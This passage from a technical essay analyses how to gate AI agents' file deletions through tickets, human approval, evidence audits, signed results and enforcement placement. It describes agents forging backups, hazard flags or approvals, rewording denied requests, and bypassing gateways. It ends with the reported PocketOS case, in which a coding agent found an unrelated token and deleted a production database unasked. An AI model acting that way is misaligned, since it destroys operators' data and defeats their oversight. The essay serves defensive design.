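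Someone could also get approval for one file and then edit the ticket to name another. ServiceNow lets a change manager choose the states in which people can still modify a ticket's items. At Stanford University IT, even approvers can't edit a change request, so they must reject it if anything needs adjusting. It is safest to read the deletion target from a saved copy of what the approver saw. The enforcement point must also confirm that the approval still holds at commit time.

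### A valid ticket and four near misses

This ticket permits the agent to delete version 7 between 7 and 11 a.m. UTC on 7 October 2026:

```json
"ticket": {
  "number": "CHG-2207",
  "status": "approved",
  "approver": "release-manager",
  "file": "installer-4.2.zip",
  "version": 7,
  "operation": "delete_version",
  "object_count": 1,
  "starts": 1791356400,
  "expires": 1791370800,
  "used": false
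}
```

Each of the other tickets below differs from it in one respect. The agent makes its request at 8 a.m.

| Ticket | Difference | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHG-2207 | None | Valid | Valid |
| CHG-2191 | It names version 6 | Invalid | Invalid |
| CHG-2198 | It approves quarantine, not deletion | Valid | Invalid |
| CHG-2203 | The head of marketing approved it, but is not responsible for the installers | Valid | Invalid |
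| CHG-2205 | The agent used it at 7:10, and an investigator has since restored version 7 | Valid | Invalid |

The earlier rule would have accepted three of the four near misses. When engineers turn the near misses into unit tests, they should leave the hazard match and the backup out of the request. Otherwise, the policy could permit the deletion on those grounds and hide a fault in the ticket check. An invalid ticket doesn't stop a deletion that has a hazard match and a backup, so an investigator who wants to keep version 7 needs to place a hold on it.

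### Approving one deletion or a whole class

CHG-2207 covers one deletion. A company can also give a standing approval for a class of deletions, such as "any installer from a release withdrawn more than a year ago". ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026) describes a similar distinction for changes to computer systems. A "standard" change is a low-risk, repeatable procedure that a board has approved in advance, while a "normal" change needs a technical review and the board's authorisation each time.

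| | Approval for one deletion | Standing approval for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Until someone has reviewed the request | None after the first approval |
| False denials | Legitimate deletions that nobody has approved yet | Legitimate deletions outside the class |
| Scope creep | Little, because the approval ends after one use | Likely, because new files can fit the old description |

The delay can be long. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Change Request Types, Statuses, and Lifecycle* defines normal changes as those with more than 48 hours between the request and the planned start. Malware would stay in the bucket that whole time if the agent couldn't quarantine it.

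The earlier illustrative figures show the downside of removing that delay. Suppose a standing approval raised the share of requests with a ticket from 80% to 95% for legitimate deletions and from 5% to 15% for illegitimate ones. The mixed rule's false denials would then fall from 2.9% to 0.7%, but its wrong permits would rise from 6.1% to 16%. Out of 1,000 requests, 900 of them legitimate, the company would have about 20 fewer false denials and about 10 more wrong permits. This would be a good trade for old installers that developers can rebuild, but a bad one for customer records.

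Scope creep can happen without anyone changing the approval. Suppose the company withdrew `installer-2.5.zip` two years ago but has now promised one customer further support. The file still fits the approved class, so the agent may delete it.

The software company HubSpot uses standing rules on a larger scale, though for access to customer accounts rather than deletion. Its engine has more than 40 rules, including some that check whether an employee is working on an open ticket for that customer. The engine approves about 5,100 of the 5,500 requests the company receives each working day. When a panel of about ten people first reviewed every rule, they found three that were too permissive, often because HubSpot had been smaller when it wrote them. They also removed two other rules that were rarely used.

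People also write standing rules that are too broad to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

A standing approval therefore needs an owner, an expiry date, a daily limit and a class that the engine can check from reliable evidence. Defining the class as "withdrawn more than a year ago, with no support contract" would protect `installer-2.5.zip`, while "old installers" would not. ServiceNow's standard changes skip the steps that create approval records, so the enforcement point would have to take the approver from the template.

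### Emergency approvals

An emergency approval should shorten the review but keep the conditions. ServiceNow's emergency changes skip peer review but still need the board's authorisation, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison requires a manager's approval beforehand. Emergency changes at Stanford start from a top-priority incident, and staff record them afterwards, according to Stanford University IT's *High Level Process Flow by Change Type*. Recording the change afterwards can't work for an agent, because the policy engine needs the ticket before it can permit anything.

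Barrett and colleagues describe a more extreme measure called breakglass, which bypasses the authorisation system completely so that engineers can repair it. They recommend restricting it to very few people. The cleanup agent should never have it, because any deletion it made that way would skip authorisation.

In the bucket, quarantine removes most of the urgency, so the final deletion of version 7 can usually wait. When it can't, an on-call engineer from the list of installer owners could give a single-use approval to delete one version within the next hour. arc42's *least privilege*, an entry in a catalogue of software qualities, gives looser example limits for emergency access, with expiry after four hours and a review within two business days.

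The reviews keep the emergency route from becoming the normal one. Barrett and colleagues warn that breakglass use can become routine without a culture of careful auditing. A team at Google might go through the past week's cases at its weekly meeting. Repeated use for the same task often indicates that the normal route lacks something. If the company approved several emergency deletions for the same reason, it could create a standing approval for them or speed up ordinary reviews.

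A slow normal route also leads staff to file non-urgent changes as emergencies. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, staff must use the emergency type for any change due in less than 48 hours, apart from standard changes, so a routine deletion planned for the next day would count as an emergency. Stanford avoids this with an "expedited" type for changes with less lead time.

### How much a human approval is worth

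The new `ticket_valid` rule can establish that an entitled person approved this exact deletion, but not that the person thought about it.

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 suggest that many people don't check an agent's requests carefully before approving them. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to run commands or take other actions, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably safe. Users may also have rejected plans only because they wanted a different approach.

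A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole table:

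| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also blocked less as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

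For a deletion rule, approval is useful evidence only to the extent that people approve good requests more often than bad ones. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If they approved safe ones at the 97% rate of ordinary users, the ratio of safe to dangerous approval rates would be only 1.1. In the earlier illustration, the ratio was 16 for a ticket and 1.5 for a backup, so such approval would be weaker evidence than the existence of a backup.

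This is probably too pessimistic for a ticket that an engineer reads at a desk. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and they were answering one request among many in the middle of another task. The 89% is also weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's article gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier blocked. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

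Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It makes both the agent and the classifier, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same article, it promotes the mode as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Research without this commercial interest also finds that people approve many actions they should refuse, though fewer than in Anthropic's study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. At one point the assistant tried to permanently delete an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or refuse each action, 12 allowed the deletion.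 Another group of 35 first wrote standing rules. In that group, 29 chose "ask me" for deletions, and 17 of those 29 approved this one when asked. An "ask me" rule postpones the decision until the request arrives, when people may be least careful.

### Asking rarely and showing the consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that better requests lead to better decisions. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much each person saw. The ratio in the table is calculated from their results.

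| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33 s |

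The best version made an approval about twice as informative as the short description did. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain, because only 20 people used each version. Even the best ratio is far below the 16 assumed for the company's tickets, so the company should measure its own reviewers before relying on 16.

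Existing tools often show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In another 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. For version 7, before a usable backup exists, a request could look like this:

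```
Permanently delete 1 file version?

The deletion target is version 7 of installer-4.2.zip in "installers". A scanner flagged it on 6 October at 12:10 UTC, and a second scanner also flagged it. The file is in quarantine, and customers cannot download it. It has no backup yet, and the next backup runs tonight. If the deletion is a mistake, the company loses this build and developers have to recreate it.

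[ Delete now ]    [ Wait for the backup ]    [ Refuse ]
```

The enforcement point should fill in these lines from the same evidence the engine uses, because the agent could leave out that no backup exists. If the reviewer chooses to delete the file, that answer can become a single-use ticket for deleting that version.

The request should also show earlier steps that change what the deletion means. Suppose the agent moves `installer-4.1.zip` into a folder for rejected files and later asks to empty the folder. That request sounds harmless unless the reviewer can see that customers were downloading one of those files the day before. In Hossain and colleagues' study, even with the best version, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on several earlier steps.

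The system also needs to send reviewers few requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource. It contrasts a system that asks five times a day with one that asks five hundred times, in which a harmful request late in the day gets routine approval. In the earlier example, the company referred only requests with a hazard match but no backup or ticket, about 18 in every 1,000. It could avoid most of those referrals by leaving the file in quarantine until a backup passes its tests, after which the rule permits the deletion without review.

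The reviewer has to be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers report such cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone else audit a share of all approvals.

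## Preventing an agent from satisfying its own conditions

A condition helps only if it holds more often for legitimate deletions than for illegitimate ones (p > q). An agent that can make the condition true at will removes this difference. Suppose the cleanup agent can flag files as malicious. It misreads an alert, flags `installer-4.1.zip` and asks to delete it. The rule finds a hazard match, just as it would for real malware, so the match is no longer evidence that the file is malicious. This is a self-satisfied condition, one that the requesting agent made true, or made to appear true, by its own actions.

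An agent can satisfy the rule's conditions itself without intending any harm. It might treat a missing flag as a gap in the records and fill it in, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a file.

### What the agent gains from each condition

With the earlier illustrative figures, the mixed rule wrongly permits 6.1% of illegitimate deletions. If the agent controls a condition and uses that control on every request, the condition's q becomes 1:

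```
Wrong permits = 1 - (1 - hazard q x backup q) x (1 - ticket q)

Agent controls
  nothing             1 - (1 - 0.02 x 0.60) x 0.95 = 1 - 0.9386 =   6.1%
  backups             1 - (1 - 0.02 x 1)    x 0.95 = 1 - 0.931  =   6.9%
  hazard flag         1 - (1 - 1 x 0.60)    x 0.95 = 1 - 0.38   =  62%
  flag and backups    1 - (1 - 1 x 1)       x 0.95 = 1 - 0      = 100%
  tickets             1 - (1 - 0.02 x 0.60) x 0    = 1 - 0      = 100%
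```

Controlling only the backups adds less than one percentage point, because the agent still needs a hazard match. If the agent also controls the flag, controlling the backups raises the figure from 62% to 100%. A company that checked each condition separately could easily dismiss the agent's control of backups as harmless.

The usual records would not reveal that an agent was satisfying its own conditions. Every permit in the decision log would have its evidence attached, and if the agent controlled the flag and the backups, false denials would fall from 2.9% to zero.

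### Honest fulfilment and manufacture

An agent can sometimes satisfy a condition itself without doing harm. For example, if version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip` has no backup yet, the agent can ask the backup service to make one early, which gives the company the backup it wanted. This is honest fulfilment, whereas manufacture means producing the evidence without achieving the condition's purpose.

| Condition | Honest fulfilment | Manufacture |
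|---|---|---|
| Backup | Asking the backup service for a copy, which a separate program then tests | Writing a false backup record, or marking an untested copy as tested |
| Ticket | Asking an owner of the installers for approval | Approving its own request, or changing the target after approval |
| Hazard match | Asking the scanner to scan the version again | Flagging the file itself, or editing the label the rule reads |

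One way to tell these conditions apart is to imagine the agent taking the step that satisfies each one for every request, including the bad ones. If it made a real backup of every target, the company could still reverse any deletion, and if it asked an owner about every target, the owner could still refuse. But if it flagged every target as a hazard, the hazard condition would no longer block any deletions.

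Wrong permits rise to 6.9% whether the agent really backs up every target or forges the records. The company can restore the files if the backups are real, but may lose some of them for good if the records are forged.

An agent can also manufacture evidence that is true. If it has write access to the bucket, it could alter a file so that a scanner correctly flags it. The bucket's rule limits the damage because the flag applies only to the altered version, and the harmless original keeps its own version number and hash. Still, anyone assessing a condition has to check who can change what the issuer examines, as well as who can change the issuer's records.

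### An agent that is also the scanner

Suppose the company has no separate scanner, and the cleanup agent reads each file and asks to delete those it judges malicious. Every request now comes with a flag, so the flag's q is 1 even if the agent is honest. If the agent mistakes `installer-4.1.zip` for malware, the flag will be wrong too.

The agent's flag can still be enough for quarantine, which the company can reverse. Deletion should require a listed hash or a second detector, as in the stricter `hazard_match` rule. But that rule compares only the detectors' names, so it would accept two copies of one model under different names. The list of accepted detectors should therefore include only those that work differently from one another and that the agent does not run.

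### An agent that drafts its own ticket

An agent that drafts a ticket satisfies the condition honestly as long as an entitled person makes the decision and sees facts that the agent did not write. The agent can still improve its chance of approval by asking repeatedly. Suppose an owner mistakenly approves 5% of requests for illegitimate deletions, and each decision is independent. After ten requests for the same file, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The ticket system should therefore show the owner earlier refusals and reject a new request for the same version of the file unless some fact has changed.

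The approval must also come from the ticket system, never from text that the agent passes on. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that accepts approvals only as events from the software running the agent. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments, expires, and has a limited number of uses. In one scenario, an agent could permanently delete emails only with standing authorisation, and an attacker had written a false claim of that authorisation into the agent's memory file. A check on where the data came from denied one request. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

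That check failed because it compared the text of the request with text from known sources, and the agent could reword the text. Requiring a real approval event avoids this weakness. In a similar refund scenario, where the operator had approved no tools in advance, the gate denied the request as unauthorised.

### Two agents that approve each other

The bucket's rule accepts approvals only from people on the list of installer owners. Suppose the company adds a reviewing agent to that list to save time, and the reviewing agent and the deleting agent can approve each other's requests. Every deletion would then have an approval from an identity other than the requester's, even though nobody outside the pair had considered it.

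One-way approval is safer, but only if the reviewing agent is separate from the cleanup agent. If the cleanup agent can start the reviewer, give it instructions or use its credentials, the two should count as one party. A reviewer that has its own credentials and gets its facts directly from the scanner can count as a separate party. It may still share the cleanup agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model, so the company should measure how often the reviewer approves bad requests.

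*AgentCap* can help with part of this by limiting the permissions agents pass to each other. The recipient gets the same action and resource, with no more time or uses than the first agent had. Messages between agents carry no authority. But these limits cover only delegated permissions, so they would not affect a reviewer that had its own right to approve. *AgentCap* can also forbid combinations of permissions, such as requesting and approving. It checks for them only within a session, so a company would need another control to keep an agent from approving in one session and deleting in the next.

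### What the agent should do when a condition is missing

A well-behaved agent reports which condition is missing and asks the issuer to supply the evidence. It also takes any permitted step that reduces the hazard in the meantime. If version 7 is still awaiting the nightly backup, the agent quarantines the file and requests an early backup. The agent should not edit any record the rule depends on, try another tool that has the same effect, or keep rewording the request until it is allowed. If it notices that it could write the scanner's flag, it should tell the company.

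In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond after a refusal. After each of 257 denials, they gave the model the correct current facts and another turn, and it always chose a safe next step, such as seeking confirmation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a refusal without those facts might not have had the same effect. The agent in the email scenario kept trying.

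The company should also penalize agents for trying to alter evidence, but not for honest requests made before the evidence is available. In *AgentCap*, each denial reduces the agent's trust score by 30%. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second denial and all permissions after the third. An agent that asked three times about version 7 before the backup finished could therefore lose all its permissions.

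### Auditing the rule

A company can find out whether a rule is self-satisfiable before deploying it:

1. List every fact the rule reads.
2. For each fact, list everyone and everything that can write it, including indirectly.
3. Start with the agent's own rights and add whatever they let it obtain. Repeat with the longer list until a full pass adds nothing.
4. If the deletion is now on the list, the agent can reach it without another party, and the rule is self-satisfiable.

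"Another party" means a person or system whose decision the agent cannot control. The backup service doesn't qualify, because it copies any file the agent names. The restore-testing program doesn't qualify either, because it checks only that the copy works, not whether the deletion is a good idea.

Suppose the company simplifies its hazard check by reading the scan result from a label on each file. Amazon's scanner GuardDuty can write such a label, according to AWS's *Using tag-based access control (TBAC) with Malware Protection for S3*. AWS's *Tagging and access control policies* states that the storage service's own policies cannot allow or deny a deletion based on a file's existing labels, so the company's enforcement point has to read the label and pass it to the engine.

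| Fact | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| "Malicious" label | The scanner, and anyone who can edit labels |
| Usable backup | The backup service, at the agent's request |
| Approved ticket | An installer owner |
| No legal hold or retention duty | The company's lawyers |
| Number of versions in the request | The agent |
| Number of recent deletions | The enforcement point |

The agent can satisfy both limits on numbers by spreading out its requests, so the limits don't affect which files it can delete. Most installers have no hold, so the audit assumes that this fact already holds. The remaining rows, together with the company's other permissions, give the steps available to the agent:

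| With this | The agent can obtain |
|---|---|
| Right to edit labels | "Malicious" label on any file |
| Right to start maintenance jobs | Right to edit labels |
| Right to request backups | Usable backup of any file |
| "Malicious" label and usable backup | Deletion |
| An owner's approval | Approved ticket |
| Approved ticket | Deletion |

The agent has the right to edit labels because it marks the files it quarantines. The second row is there because maintenance jobs run under a role that can edit labels, and the agent can choose what a job does. The first audit finds the deletion quickly:

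```
Start     edit labels, start jobs, request backups
Pass 1    + "malicious" label, usable backup
Pass 2    + deletion
Pass 3    nothing new
```

The company then takes away the agent's right to edit labels and repeats the audit:

```
Start     start jobs, request backups
Pass 1    + edit labels, usable backup
Pass 2    + "malicious" label
Pass 3    + deletion
Pass 4    nothing new
```

The agent can still reach the deletion by a longer route. A review of its direct rights would have missed this route, so the audit has to continue until it finds nothing new. Once the company also removes label editing from the maintenance role, the usable backup is the last item added to the list. The agent then can't reach the deletion without either the scanner or an owner.

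Cloud permissions give an agent more indirect ways to satisfy or bypass its conditions. AWS provides a template that stops others from writing GuardDuty's label, but warns that some users with access may still be able to override it. The audit therefore has to include everyone who can use the scanner's role. According to Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage*, a user whose role has a condition for a storage account still gets unrestricted access if they also hold that role without a condition for the whole subscription. For conditions based on labels, Microsoft recommends a role that includes permissions for label operations, so the audit should check whether users with that role can change the labels that restrict them.

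Labels can even cause deletions directly. AWS lets customers set up storage rules that automatically delete files labelled as malicious. If the company used such a rule, an agent that could write the label could delete files without requesting a deletion. The audit should list this bypass as another step that leads to deletion.

### Why no audit works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked a more general version of the audit's question. They represented a computer system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, subjects or objects. A system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell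 that did not have it before.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. To do so, they built a table that simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and its rights record the symbol in that cell. The right in question leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether that will happen. The tape can grow without limit, so the simulation needs commands that create new subjects.

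The question is decidable in restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, although they considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable in systems without commands that create anything, but it is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially with the size of the system. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more practical system in the same year. The time needed there grows only in proportion to the size of the system, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

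The company's audit is fast because it adds items from a fixed list and never removes one. Each pass adds at least one item or ends the audit, so a list of 20 items needs at most 21 passes. Never removing items occasionally causes a false alarm. If the agent had to give up one right to gain another, the audit would count both and might report a route that doesn't exist. It won't miss a route as long as the list is complete.

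A complete audit has to cover removals, because removing something can also open a route. For example, removing a legal hold makes a deletion possible, so the audit treats "no legal hold" as a fact that someone can write. This is easy to get wrong. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One came from wrongly assuming that systems with one change per command are monotonic, which roughly means that removals can be ignored.

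A fixed list is also impossible if the agent can create new roles, agents or rules. The simplest policy is to fail the audit whenever the agent has such a right.

Harrison and colleagues recommended deleting "reliable" subjects from the table before testing it. Otherwise, the test would report a leak merely because a trusted person could give away the right. The company follows this advice in its audit by leaving out the scanner and the installer owners.

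### Separating the duties

If the audit finds a route to the deletion, the company can break it by separating duties, so that no single party controls every step of a sensitive action. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson for this principle. In the bucket example, the agent requests the deletion, the scanner and the backup service supply evidence, the owners approve tickets, and engineers maintain the rule.

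The company has to wait for the other parties, and a small company may not have enough people to keep the roles apart. Separation can also make a legitimate deletion impossible. *AgentCap* includes a program that analyses policies before deployment. It found that a customer-service policy unintentionally prevented every agent from using `delete_customer`, because the prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations. The company should therefore run its audit again with the scanner and the owners included, and check that the deletion is now possible.

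Removing the agent's write access to the evidence is usually the easiest form of separation. The agent can still add its quarantine label, because AWS's storage service can restrict which labels a user may add. The policy should deny any request that includes the scanner's label, as AWS's template does. A policy that checks only for a permitted label would let the agent add the scanner's label alongside it. However, the agent can no longer correct an incorrect scanner label, so someone else has to.

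### Signed evidence

Sometimes evidence has to pass through the agent, for example if the scanner can't send its results directly to the enforcement point. The scanner can then sign each result with a private key that the agent doesn't have, so any change the agent makes to the result would invalidate the signature.

The signature has to cover enough detail to prevent reuse. In the system Zhu and colleagues tested, it covers the claim, action, object, object version and scope, and the verifier also checks that the approval is recent.

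Their experiments suggest that this check should not be left to the model. They gave four models approvals with invalid signatures and recorded how often each requested the protected action anyway. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool's own check blocked every request, as it was built to do, so the informative result is how much the models differed.

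Signing requires the company to store, protect and replace keys. It can't correct a false alarm, because a signature proves who issued a result, not that it is true. If the agent can use the scanner's key, or make the scanner sign any result the agent supplies, the signature adds no protection.

### Checking where the target came from

An attacker may still tell the agent what to delete, even if the agent can't alter the evidence. *AgentCap* addresses this by recording where a request's arguments came from. A company could require the file name and version to come from a scanner alert or a person's task. A note in the bucket telling the agent to delete `installer-4.1.zip` would not be an acceptable source.

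The researchers tested the whole system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent.

| Model and test | Successful attacks without *AgentCap* | With *AgentCap* | Drop in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
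| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the results don't isolate the effect of checking arguments. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy didn't protect or sources it didn't mark as untrusted. The system also can't detect when a policy trusts the wrong source. For example, if the company trusted file labels and the agent could edit them, an argument taken from a label would pass the check.

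Checks on the origin of text can also obstruct ordinary work. In the *AGATE* evaluation, 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one denial.

Two other parts of *AgentCap* would be unsuitable as deletion conditions, though they resemble evidence. The model selects its own intent from a permitted list, so selecting "remove malware" is not evidence that the file is malware. The system can also require the agent to hold permission for an earlier step, but having permission to check for a backup would not show that the agent found one.

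### Requiring two signers

A company can also require two parties to approve a ticket. Zhu and colleagues measure the protection by the "authority cut", the smallest number of signers who could together produce a valid approval for a false claim. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the policy requires two signatures or any two out of three. The bucket's mixed rule has a cut of one, because a single owner's ticket can permit a deletion no matter how many detectors the other route requires.

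Suppose each owner signs 80% of legitimate requests and 5% of illegitimate ones, independently of the others. The table shows the effect on the mixed rule:

| Signatures needed for a ticket | False denials | Wrong permits |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Both of two owners | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Any two of three owners | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Any two of three, with the agent controlling one signature | 0.6% | 10.8% |

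Requiring two of three signatures looks best, but the figure for false denials is optimistic because all three signatures will be missing if nobody has opened a ticket. As the last row shows, giving the agent one of the three signatures is worse than relying on a single owner, because the agent then needs only one of the two remaining owners to make a mistake.

The protection also depends on separate credentials, because an administrator who can sign for both owners can meet the two-signature requirement alone. The enforcement point must also confirm at commit time that both signatures cover the same request.

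Zhu and colleagues observed the expected pattern with Claude. When one signature was enough, a single compromised signer raised the share of false claims Claude chose to act on from 0% to 40%. When the policy required two, that share stayed at 0% until both signers were compromised, then rose to 33%. A possible drawback is that Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims under a two-out-of-three policy. Nemotron often requested the action even when no valid approval was possible. Requiring more signatures therefore limits which requests the tool accepts but doesn't reliably stop the model from making invalid ones.

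### When a model extracts the facts

The bucket's rule reads structured fields, but some facts exist only as text, such as a ticket's description of the file. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such text into a few predefined values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The decision then follows fixed rules. Before deployment, a program called a solver checks whether any combination of values would violate the company's safety requirements.

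This is safer than asking a model whether to allow the deletion, because the model can't invent a new kind of exception. But the model can still choose the wrong value, and the solver can't detect that error. The researchers acknowledge that extraction depends on the model's understanding of language.

Anyone who can write the text could influence the fact extracted from it, so the audit should list them all as writers. That includes the cleanup agent if it drafts the ticket that a model reads to decide which version the owner meant. Using the same model to draft and read the ticket makes the problem worse, since it may misread the ticket the same way twice.

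In *ActGov*'s tests, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, a collection of less predictable tasks. However, those attacks tried to redirect the agent, and someone who knew about the extraction step could write text to mislead that step instead. The system also blocked useful work. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 77% to 60%. It fell to 10% when the rules came from AgentDojo, because they were too restrictive for unfamiliar tasks.

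For deletions, the company should let extracted facts make the decision stricter but never more permissive. If a model reads a ticket comment as "keep this file for the investigation", the enforcement point can hold the request and ask the owner. If it reads a comment as approval to delete version 7, the owner should still have to enter the version and approve the deletion in the ticket system. A misreading would then cause a delay at worst, and the agent could not obtain a deletion through the way it words its text.

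## Placing the check so that every deletion meets it at commit time

A rule has no effect on a deletion that never reaches the policy engine, even if the agent can't satisfy the rule's conditions alone. The company therefore has to put the enforcement point where every deletion passes through it. It also has to make sure that the facts that justified a permit are still true when the file is deleted.

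### Where the check can run

The simplest place for the check is the agent's own software, where AI SDK and Strands Agents run theirs. A handler there can use the conversation and the user's task, but it runs only for calls that the framework makes. Many agents also have a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. A handler attached to a `delete_version` tool does not run when the agent runs an equivalent command in the shell. A handler on the shell tool does run, but it has to recognise a deletion from the text of the command, which may only start a script that contains the deletion.

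A gateway between agents and their tools, like the one in Bedrock AgentCore, covers every agent that connects through it, and an agent cannot switch it off by changing its own settings. But an agent that finds a storage key can bypass the gateway by sending requests straight to the storage service.

The storage service receives every deletion, whether an agent, a person or a scheduled job requests it. It is also the only one of these places where the check and the deletion can be a single step. However, it has less information. It can enforce a legal hold but has no record of the company's tickets, and customers can use only the conditions the provider supports.

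For the bucket, the company can combine the last two. The storage service's policy denies deletion to every identity except the enforcement point's account, and the enforcement point looks up the evidence. A stray key belonging to the agent or a developer then can't delete anything. The same denial has to cover other ways of losing a file, such as overwriting it, deleting the bucket, changing the bucket's automatic clean-up rules or destroying the encryption key. The company must guard the enforcement point's key more carefully than any other, and should never keep it on a machine where an agent runs.

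### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

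The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used `curl`, a command for sending web requests, to send one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

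When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The request itself is undisputed, because Railway published the same command in its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives that date, and Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident and describes his customers' difficulties on the following Saturday morning. A press article in the database's *Report 7311* (2026) has "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday.

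More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers worked without their recent records for about three days. Crane spent Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Early accounts end before the data was recovered: TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) describes the manual rebuilding, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss". On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that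 the customer has all its data back, though the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both, and he quotes Railway's documentation in support. Abdelwahab writes that the request also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from. On either account, a deletion rule could not have counted the visible backups as usable, because the same request deleted them or marked them as deleted.

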